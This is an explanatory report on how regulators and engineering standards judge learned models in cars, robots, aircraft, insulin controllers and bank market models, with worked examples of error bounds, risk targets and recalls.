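The hardest part of the proof is bounding the model's error relative to the real system. Errors measured at some states can bound the error at the states between them if there is a limit on how fast the error changes. Suppose the error is at most 0.02 at test points spaced 0.1 metres apart, and changes by at most 0.5 per metre. Every state in the tested range is within 0.05 metres of a test point, so the error never exceeds 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.045. This proves the bound for the whole range only if the assumed limit on the rate of change is correct, and finite data can't establish that.

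Conformal prediction can bound the error of any network with high probability. An engineer runs the system 99 times, records the model's largest error in each run and sorts the results. The next run's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is at most the 95th smallest recorded error with at least 95% probability. The engineer takes only one error from each run because errors within a run are related.

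Like any measured bound, one from conformal prediction holds only under the conditions of the test runs. The 95% is also an average over all runs, so a glucose model could meet it overall while failing most of the time for one unusual patient. Calibrating an error bound that fails only once in a million runs would take at least 999,999 runs, so conformal prediction does not remove the need for extensive testing.

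| Evidence | What can still go wrong if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| Proof for all states, as for the segway | Nothing within the stated property |
| Proved probability, as for the tilt-rotor | Up to 5% of runs fail |
| Random sampling of states, as with ten variables | The conditions fail in an unknown small region |
| Conformal prediction at 95% | Up to 5% of runs exceed the error bound, perhaps mostly in one group |

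Engineers can also check a proof's assumptions while the system runs. After each step, a monitor compares the new measurement with the prediction. If they differ by more than the error the proof assumes, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor can switch the system to a fallback. By then the unexpected movement has already happened, so the safe set needs enough margin to absorb it.

Some faults never trigger such a monitor. If the lane sensor always reads 0.2 metres too far to the right, the controller still halves the reading at every step, as the model predicts. The readings settle at zero while the car drives 0.2 metres left of the centre. A second sensor with different faults could reveal the error.

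## What regulators and standards require of vehicles and robots

A company that builds a driverless car, a robot or an autopilot has to persuade other people that it is safe. These may be officials or independent assessors before a sale, and investigators or a judge after a crash. Most major rules for road vehicles and industrial robots call for a reasoned argument supported by tests, and for monitoring once the machine is in use. None requires a mathematical proof about a learned model. Aviation rules come closest to requiring formal evidence, but Europe's detailed aviation rules for machine learning are still proposals.

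Engineering standards are documents that industry experts agree on. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but regulators and courts often use them to judge whether a company took enough care.

### Faults and wrong predictions

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for the electronics in cars, and it deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The rating sets how strict the requirements are, on a scale from A to D. A complete loss of braking on a motorway would get a D. At that level, random hardware failures must cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours of operation. The standard sets no such limit for software, because programming errors are present from the start and don't occur at random. Instead, it specifies how engineers should write,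 review and test code. It recommends formal verification of individual software units at levels C and D, though a company can choose other methods.

A learned model can make a wrong prediction even when the hardware works and the code does what its designers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that can result from such errors without a fault. Engineers look for an insufficiency, such as a predictor trained on few towed vehicles, and for the triggering condition that makes it dangerous, such as a truck pulling a pickup backwards at an angle.

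ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers have to write safety requirements for the learned component itself, such as the largest error allowed in stated conditions. They also have to manage training data as carefully as code and look for situations missing from the data.

### One wrong prediction under ISO 21448

A robotaxi might predict that a car edging out of a driveway will keep going, but the car stops in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's brakes, sensors and computer all work, so ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, does little to address the error. Zoox filed a recall over a similar error.

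Under ISO 21448, the company first describes what the robotaxi should do and where, here driving on city streets at up to 45 mph. It then identifies the hazard, a collision with the stopped car, and traces it to an insufficiency in the predictor, which assigns too much confidence to a single path. The triggering condition is a car that edges out and stops.

Next, the company decides how much risk it will accept. ISO 21448 requires such a criterion but does not supply the number. Say that the company allows one injury from this hazard per 100 million miles. Most wrong predictions hurt nobody. Suppose that the other car is close enough for a collision in 10% of cases, that nobody manages to avoid it in 50% of those, and that 20% of the collisions injure someone. The permitted rate of wrong predictions is then

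(1 per 100 million miles)/(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 1 per million miles

By the 3/n rule for clean test records, three million miles without such a prediction would demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. If the company counted only injuries, it would need 300 million miles. This reduction depends on the three percentages, which also need evidence. If half of the collisions cause injuries, rather than a fifth, the company needs 7.5 million miles instead of three million.

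The company can retrain the predictor to give several possible paths, or it can keep the robotaxi off faster roads, as Zoox did until it had a fix. Engineers test the change on the known scenario at different speeds, distances and angles. They also use more driving and randomised simulation to search for unknown triggering conditions. The change can itself create a hazard, such as needless hard braking, which the engineers must analyse in the same way. After release, the company keeps watching for new triggering conditions.

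A proof could replace many tests of a known scenario. For example, engineers might prove that the planner always leaves room to stop if the other car brakes no harder than a stated limit. Such a proof would not help them discover unknown scenarios.

### The safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A broad claim, such as "the robotaxi leaves room for a car that stops", depends on narrower ones. Engineers might prove that the planner reserves enough distance as long as errors in position stay below half a metre, and use measurements to show that they do. An independent assessor then looks for gaps, such as measurements taken only in dry weather.

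The standard also requires companies to keep testing the argument while the product is in use. If the robotaxi records a position error of 0.7 metres, the second claim is false, even if nobody was hurt, and the company has to repair the argument. A safety case shows where a proof fits in the argument and which assumptions the proof needs. The method's main weakness is that the company that wants to sell the product usually writes the case, and a persuasive document can hide a bad assumption.

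### Industrial robots and the distance to a worker

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to industrial robots and the workplaces around them. If a robot shares space with people, one permitted method is to stop it before anyone can reach it. Let v be the robot's speed towards the person, T the time it takes to react, S the further time it takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while braking. In simplified form, the robot must start to stop when the distance falls to

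1.6(T + S) + vT + B + margin

The 1.6 is an assumed walking speed in metres per second, and the margin covers sensor errors and hands that reach past the sensor's boundary. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, the distance is 0.89 metres plus the margin.

This distance does not shrink when a learned model predicts that the worker is about to turn away. The robot's planner can be a neural network of any size, because a separate safety function stops the arm. The manufacturer has to show that this function is reliable, which in many cases means that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours.

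| Standard | Main evidence | Numerical target | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis, reviews and tests | For random hardware failures | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected work |
| ISO 21448 | Argument and tests | The company sets its own | Reassess hazards and triggering conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Argument about the learned component, and tests | The company sets its own | Check new data and the new model against the safety requirements |
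| UL 4600 | Safety case with independent assessment | The company sets its own | Update every affected part of the case |
| ISO 10218 | Tests and reliability calculations | For safety functions | Repeat the risk assessment |

### US crash reports and recalls

The United States does not require federal approval for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own cars to federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not the prediction of other drivers' movements. Federal regulators usually act on a learned predictor only after something has gone wrong. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

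NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. According to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA issued this version on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16. It covers driverless cars and cars with driver assistance, which steer and brake while a human supervises. For cars with driver assistance, a company must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if the car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving these cars just because the car needs towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change and argues that the department should strengthen the program. A wrong prediction that ends in a near miss meets none of these conditions, so the reports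 provide little evidence of how often predictors fail.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. This duty led to the recalls over the bus, the towed pickup and the driveway. The manufacturer does not have to prove to NHTSA that its new software is safe before installing it, but NHTSA can investigate whether the remedy works.

### A UN regulation and a British law

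On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two parallel texts. The first, UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), suits countries that approve vehicles before sale, including those of the European Union. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), suits those countries and also ones where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States and Canada. It has no effect in a country until that country writes it into national law.

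News reports disagree about when the UN rules for self-driving cars take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date at about a month after adoption. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* carries an AFP interview in which the secretary of the UN working party expects them to take effect in January 2027. The January date fits the procedure for UN regulations, which gives countries six months to object, so Regulation No. 185 is probably not yet in force.

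A manufacturer will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The regulation relies on these and on monitoring after sale more than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). WAM reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules set no single metric for this, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the draft.

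Simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria. A company that tests its car inside a learned simulator would have to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. It is still unsettled how much evidence will be enough. In mid-2026 the guidance for manufacturers and authorities was a draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as a final validation of the technology.

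Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark. Its safety principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company is responsible for keeping it that way. Withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

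### Machines and the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. It covers industrial robots and includes a requirement similar to a safe set, that a machine whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm, an outside body must assess it. This assessment is not required if the learned part only proposes movements and a conventional function stops the arm, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving".

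The EU AI Act adds general duties for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
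|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the laws for each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The amended Act applies only a few of its articles to these products, although FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, still lists them among the products with duties from August 2028. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Since July 27, 2026, it has also had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars and aircraft.

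The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that functions which only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk. A learned model that saves energy in a robot arm could still qualify if a bad prediction could make the arm hit a worker. Its designer might answer that a separate stop function removes the danger, and the proof or tests of that function would then become evidence about whether the model is legally a safety component.

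A company that sells a high-risk system before the duties for such systems take effect can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the network with a retrained one could end this exemption. Systems that must comply need a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

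### Aviation

Aircraft regulators have long required any failure that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot show this, because it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Regulators instead rely on analysis of the whole system and on strict rules for developing software. They do not assign software a failure rate.

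Those development rules call for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they cannot do for a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore adding rules for data and training. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the authorities should ask an applicant what conditions the model is supposed to work in, how well the data represent those conditions, and how the applicant verified that the model generalises to new inputs and tolerates disturbances. The agency also expects checks after approval for changing data and declining performance.

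EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* goes further than the road standards. It calls for quantified bounds on generalisation, that is, on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its development data. It also treats formal methods as a possible way to verify robustness. However, a generalisation bound is usually statistical and does not show that an aircraft stays within a safe set of states.

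The guidance is not yet law. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA left systems that learn by trial and error for later. A further draft of the guidance, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, 2026, adds trial-and-error learning and aircraft functions with little or no human supervision.

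| Law or proposal | Main evidence before use | Numerical target | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | None for driving software | None | The company decides, but a fix for a safety defect needs a recall |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, audit and tests | None | The authority can extend the approval or ask for more tests |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence of safe and legal driving | None | The government can vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
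| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and tests | None for learned behaviour | Learning must not alter settings or rules in a way that creates a hazard |
| EU AI Act | Documents, risk management and tests | The provider declares its accuracy | Substantial changes need a new assessment |
| EASA's proposals | Analysis and tests of data and model | Existing targets for the whole aircraft | Controlled updates and monitoring |

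### Does a proof make approval cheaper?

Proofs have reduced testing for conventional software. The developers of Line 14, a driverless Paris metro line that opened in 1998, proved that the line's safety-critical code matched its specification. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) reports that these proofs replaced the usual tests of individual modules. Airbus likewise replaced some module tests with proofs for software on its A380. Aviation standards have explicitly allowed this substitution since 2011, and *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes it as cost-effective at Airbus and Dassault.

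Learned models have a shorter record. In 2023 EASA and the aerospace company Collins published a joint study of a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods to check, among other things, that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimate. Kushner and colleagues made the same kind of check for insulin. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. They proved some properties, found violations of others and ran out of time on a few. Both studies show that engineers can obtain formal evidence for small networks, but neither was an approval, so they do not show that such evidence saves money.

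Sceptics can point out that the metro's developers had a complete specification to prove the code against, whereas nobody has one for how other drivers behave. The road rules described above also specify no reduction in testing in return for a proof, so a company would pay for the proof and still have to drive the test miles, measure the model's errors and search for unknown hazards. In aviation, an applicant that relies on a verification program instead of tests may have to show that the program is trustworthy. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools. If people check a tool's output fully and independently, the tool may need no approval of its own.

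Proving the safety filter correct, instead of the network, has the strongest economic case. A manufacturer that retrains its network every month could keep the same proof because the filter has not changed. It would still have to remeasure the error of the filter's own model, since a new network can steer the machine into states the old one never reached.

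## What regulators require of medical devices

A US carmaker can put new driving software on the road without federal approval, but a company that sells software to dose insulin first needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It has to show that the software works in patients, that it stays safe when a sensor or connection fails, and that its engineers have controlled the hazards they identified. European law makes similar demands. Neither the American nor the European rules require a mathematical proof, although one could replace some of the testing.

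### The US rule for insulin controllers

The FDA calls software that calculates the doses in an automated insulin system an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". Other companies may make the system's sensor and pump. The first such controller was Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ. A new kind of device automatically starts in class III, the strictest class, whatever its risk. Tandem applied for a lower class in July 2019, and five months later the FDA put Control-IQ in class II, subject to conditions called special controls. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added these conditions to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

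| Subject | What the company must show or build |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | Good performance in the intended patients and in realistic situations, normally with each type of insulin |
| Children | Evidence that children can use the device safely, or a warning against such use |
| Users | A study in which intended users operate the device safely |
| Sensor and pump | Connections only to types that the FDA has cleared or judged suitable |
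| Lost connection | Safe treatment while the connection is down and after it returns |
| Data outside the specified range | Continued safe operation |
| Records | A log of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Hazards | An analysis that links hazards to controls validated in the final design |

The rule sets no numerical limits for clinical performance, such as a minimum time in range, a maximum dose or an acceptable rate of low glucose. The FDA judges whether the evidence is good enough. The rule also has no separate conditions for learned models.

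Later companies can use a shorter procedure, the 510(k), if they show that their controller is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm through this procedure in December 2025, about six months after receiving the application. A controller built on a neural dynamics model might not qualify if the network raised new kinds of safety questions. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* shows that a separate rule covers software that only recommends changes to insulin treatment.

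Clinical trials are usually too small to measure rare harm. In the main trial of Control-IQ, 112 people used the system for six months, or 56 patient-years, and none had severe low glucose. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 events per 100 patient-years. The special controls therefore allow the FDA to require further data collection after a controller goes on sale.

If the Omnipod 5 controller receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, according to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces. This limit does not rely on a glucose forecast, but its safety depends on the basal rate someone has entered.

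### Dose limits and test patients

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives advice on devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, including ventilators, anaesthesia machines and insulin systems. The guidance is not binding, and companies can meet the legal requirements in other ways.

It recommends considering several limits on treatment, including the size of a dose, how quickly the dose can change, and the total given so far. The total should include any drug that the body has not yet responded to. For example, suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 100, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The calculated dose is 2 units, but if 1.5 units from an earlier dose have not yet acted, the right dose is 0.5. A controller that ignores the earlier insulin gives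 2 units, and the patient's glucose falls to 40.

A fixed limit of 2 units of active insulin would prevent this overdose even if the controller's model were wrong. It would still allow 2 units for a patient at 60 mg/dL with no active insulin, so the controller also needs a rule that stops insulin when glucose is low.

The guidance also recommends a fallback mode for faults and a way for the user to take over safely. The device should warn the user when it is close to its limits, because automatic treatment can hide a patient's decline. If a machine keeps raising a drug dose to hold blood pressure steady, the blood pressure alarm may never sound.

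Companies can use simulated patients to test more situations than a clinical trial could cover. The FDA notes that the model used for testing will generally differ from the one used to design the controller, and may include more of the body's responses. This difference matters for learned models because testing won't reveal an error that the simulated patient shares with the controller.

For controllers that use machine learning, the guidance recommends describing the model, its training and the patients whose data it used. The guidance is not meant to give detailed advice on machine learning, and it suggests that companies discuss their design and test plan with the agency.

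### How simulated patients replaced animals

Before 2008, researchers tested an artificial pancreas on animals and then on people. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace the animal tests. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control algorithms. In April 2008, the agency relied solely on simulated tests of a control algorithm's safety and effectiveness when it allowed a clinical trial of the algorithm.

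The simulator contained 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each virtual patient followed the same physiological equations with different values for 26 parameters, such as how strongly insulin reduces the liver's glucose production. Other parts simulated sensor errors, the pump's small separate doses, and the delay before insulin reaches the blood. Kovatchev and colleagues checked the virtual patients in three ways:

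- They compared the effect of correction doses with its known range in real children and adults.
- They reproduced glucose records from a study of children with type 1 diabetes.
- They reproduced records from adults whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered.

An animal study uses few subjects, so it shows little about how patients differ. The simulator could test a controller on 300 different simulated patients, including in situations too dangerous to create in a person. But Kovatchev and colleagues stress that good simulation results do not guarantee good results in patients and cannot replace clinical trials.

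Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the first version lacked reliable data on how the parameters vary together, except in adults without diabetes. The team kept that pattern of variation and shifted some averages to represent type 1 diabetes, then shifted the averages again to represent children and adolescents.

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that real patients using closed-loop systems had low glucose much more often than the simulator's virtual patients. The simulator had therefore made controllers look safer than they were. For the 2013 version, its developers strengthened insulin's effect at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. They checked the new insulin effect against data from 32 patients in whom researchers had lowered glucose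 to 50 mg/dL.

Even that version gave the same response to identical meals at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes a 2017 version that added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator does not model physical activity, so it cannot show whether a controller is safe during exercise.

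The FDA accepted the simulator in place of preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists artificial pancreas systems, modified insulins and glucose sensors as examples. Papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", which overstates the FDA's decision. The acceptance does not authorise anyone to treat patients using its predictions, and it does not automatically extend to a neural network trained on the simulator's output.

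### What a learned simulator would have to match

The FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out how to justify trust in a simulation model. Lenz (2022), in a work with the same title, reports from the draft guidance that FDA reviewers often received simulation results without a clear reason to trust the model. The final guidance applies to models based on physics or known mechanisms. Pathmanathan (2024), in a presentation for the FDA with the same title, explains that it excludes purely data-driven models. For a hybrid model, it covers only the parts based on known mechanisms.

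This guidance therefore doesn't set out a process for learned patient simulators, but a company with one could follow the same reasoning. It would start with a narrow question about the real world, such as "Does the controller prevent dangerously low blood sugar if someone takes insulin for a meal and then doesn't eat it?" It would then state how much of the answer depends on the simulator and how much on other tests. The more harm a wrong answer could do, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be.

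The company would next decide what evidence to collect and, preferably before collecting it, what result would be good enough. For the missed meal, the simulator's predictions should match new data from people who took insulin without eating. Everyday records contain few clear cases of this, so the company would probably need a supervised experiment, like the one used to improve the Virginia and Padova simulator.

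To match that simulator, a learned one would also need a wide range of virtual patients, realistic sensor and pump errors, and correct responses to doses that real patients rarely take. Low glucose needs particular attention, because the digital twins of Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues produced too little of it around meals. The FDA accepted the 2008 simulator even though it also underestimated low glucose, so the agency does not necessarily require perfection. But regulators now know about this failure and have good reason to look for it.

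Patient models are also beginning to guide treatment directly. The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *Digital Twin Technology* (2025) describes a study in which people with type 1 diabetes used digital twins to try out changes to their insulin settings before making them. Their time in the safe glucose range rose from 72% to 77%. This result supports using the twins this way, with a person deciding whether to make each change, but it does not show that a controller could safely act on the twins' predictions every five minutes.

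### Permission for future updates

A company that retrains a model may need new FDA clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a company to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described there without a new application for each one.

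The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device software, issued in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change could affect another.

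A plan for a glucose model might allow retraining on new data from the same sensor and the same type of patient. The company could promise to release a new version under the plan only if its error does not increase for adults or children, extra insulin never raises its predicted glucose, and the controller passes a fixed set of simulated emergencies. Extending the device to pregnant women would need a new application, because it would change whom the device is for.

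A separate FDA guidance covers AI-enabled device software more generally, from design to monitoring after sale. The agency published a draft in January 2025 and had not finalized it by the end of that year. The draft recommends reporting a model's performance for each relevant patient group and planning how to detect a decline in performance once the device is in use. These recommendations would not be binding even if the guidance were finalized.

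### Three engineering standards

ISO 14971, the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. For example, if a glucose model causes an excessive dose once in 10,000 decisions, a controller that decides every five minutes would give about 10.5 such doses a year. If 1% of them cause severe low glucose, the average patient would have one such event about every ten years.

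If a separate dose limit blocks 99% of the excessive doses, the rate falls to about one event per 950 patient-years, which is still about 105 events a year among 100,000 users. The company decides in advance what risk is acceptable, though a regulator can disagree. The standard puts safe design first, then protective measures such as a dose limit, and warnings to the user last. It also requires the company to revise its estimates when it learns of new problems after sale.

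IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. It puts software in class A if a failure cannot cause injury, B if it can cause a minor injury, and C if it can cause death or serious injury. Higher classes require more detailed design and testing. An independent safeguard outside the software can justify a lower class, which gives companies a reason to keep a dose limiter separate from a learned model. The standard has no special method for checking a network's weights, so following it does not show that the network learned, for example, the effect of insulin correctly.

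IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that control a patient's physiology. It requires engineers to specify how quickly the controlled quantity should respond and how far it may overshoot its target. They must also analyse disturbances, such as meals when the device controls glucose, and define what happens after a fault. The FDA recommends this standard and ISO 14971 in its closed-loop guidance. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for how device companies manage quality.

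### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts a therapeutic device in class III, the highest risk class, if its built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment. The regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example. An automated insulin system can therefore be in class III in Europe, although the US puts its controller in class II.

Before selling a class III device, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The notified body reviews the design, the risk management and the clinical evidence. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions for modified versions or equivalents of existing devices. After the device goes on sale, the company must update its safety report at least once a year.

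The regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and requires devices to limit the danger from a single fault. Companies usually show compliance by following the same three engineering standards, although they can use other methods. As adopted, the regulation has no direct counterpart to the US change control plan, so a retrained model may need further review. The EU AI Act will add duties for many AI-based devices from August 2028.

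### Pumps that stopped and sensors that read low

The largest recent recalls did not involve wrong predictions by a learned model. "Recall" here includes corrections that let patients keep the device. The reports do not prove that the fault caused every injury.

| Product and year | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem's t:connect app for iPhone, 2024 | Repeated crashes and restarts drained the pump's battery | 224 injuries, no deaths |
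| Medtronic MiniMed 600 and 700 pumps, 2024 | A drop or knock could shorten battery life | 170 cases of very high glucose and 11 of diabetic ketoacidosis in the US |
| Tandem t:slim X2 pumps, 2025 | A speaker fault could stop insulin delivery | 59 injuries, no deaths |
| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, 2025 | Some sensors gave false low readings for long periods | 736 serious events and 7 deaths worldwide by November 2025 |

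In the three pump recalls, the main danger was too little insulin. A patient whose pump stops can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. A safety case that relies on switching off the pump must therefore also show that someone will notice and restore treatment.

False low readings create a similar problem. A controller that acts on them will reduce or stop insulin for a patient whose glucose may already be high. A proof that the controller always stops insulin at low readings would still be correct, but the patient would be harmed because the reading was wrong.

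In late 2023, Insulet recalled its Omnipod 5 app for Android because the dosing calculator ignored a decimal point if it was the first character entered, so a user who typed .5 units could get a dose of 5 units. The fault was in ordinary code, and a test or proof covering all permitted entries could have found it.

Learned models may be absent from these recalls because few pumps use them to predict the effects of doses. The recalls therefore provide little evidence about how safe such models would be. When a learned controller causes harm, the logs that the US rule requires should help investigators reconstruct the commands it gave. Investigators would also need the exact model version and the inputs it received to find out why the controller gave those commands.

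### Where a proof could save work

| Evidence | What a proof could replace |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | Nothing, because the US rule explicitly requires data |
| Study of users | Nothing |
| Tests of a dose limit or the handling of bad data | Many tests of individual inputs |
| Simulated patients in extreme conditions | Some simulations, for patients who follow the stated equations |
| Tests after retraining | Some repeated checks, if the change plan includes the proof |

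The change control plan is probably the best place to use Kushner and colleagues' check that extra insulin never raises predicted glucose. The check could run automatically after every retraining, but the company would still have to test the model's accuracy separately.

The FDA would examine a proof about glucose itself more closely. It accepts that mathematical analysis can support claims about a controller's stability and performance, but recommends explaining the method's limits, how its simplifications affect the result, and how fallback modes make up for them. Singh and colleagues' proof leaves out the delay before injected insulin reaches the blood, so a company relying on it would need other evidence that the controller stays safe with that delay.

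## What regulators require of financial models and trading systems

A bank can usually start hedging with a new market model without asking its regulator, whereas a company needs permission before it can sell an insulin controller. The bank needs approval only for certain uses, mainly to calculate the capital it must hold against losses. Financial regulators rely more on rules for checking models and orders. They expect banks to have important models checked by people who did not build them, and they require firms to block any order that breaks a limit, whether a neural network or a person produced it.

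Neither set requires a mathematical proof. The EU AI Act adds little, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

### Guidance on model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the letter SR 11-7. It was the main US guidance on model risk until April 2026, when the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

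The new letter keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine a model throughout its life and have enough independence and authority to force changes. They check whether its design makes sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it in use. Models that affect large portfolios or measure the bank's own risks get the most attention.

SR 26-2 has little legal force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of a model leads to an unsafe practice or breaks a law. The guidance covers other AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, and it defines neither term. A neural SDE that simulates option prices is probably covered, since "generative AI" usually means systems that produce text or images. A network that places its own hedging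 trades is harder to classify because it might count as agentic.

Britain's counterpart is the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The regulator expects each firm to make a senior manager responsible for model risk and to assess itself against five principles at least once a year. *Guideline E-23*, from OSFI, Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, takes effect in May 2027.

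| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and some investment firms that calculate capital with their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Who validates | People with enough expertise and independence | A function with separate reporting lines from the developers | Reviewers independent of development |
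| Models that change by themselves | Validation depends on how often and how much a model changes | Compare outputs before and after material changes with real outcomes | Monitoring must handle automatic changes to parameters |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

### Validating a learned market model

Suppose a bank wants to hedge index options with a neural SDE like that of Cohen and colleagues. A proof that its simulated prices satisfy the no-arbitrage conditions would answer one of the validator's questions about the design, but it would not show that the model captures how prices move. The validator would therefore also test the model on a period the developers had not used and compare it with a simpler model. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the Heston model hedged some single options better than the neural SDE.

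A validator who saw that result could approve the learned model only for other portfolios. The validator might also restrict it to options with one month to two years until expiry, or let the bank use it to choose hedges but not to estimate extreme losses. The Federal Reserve warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

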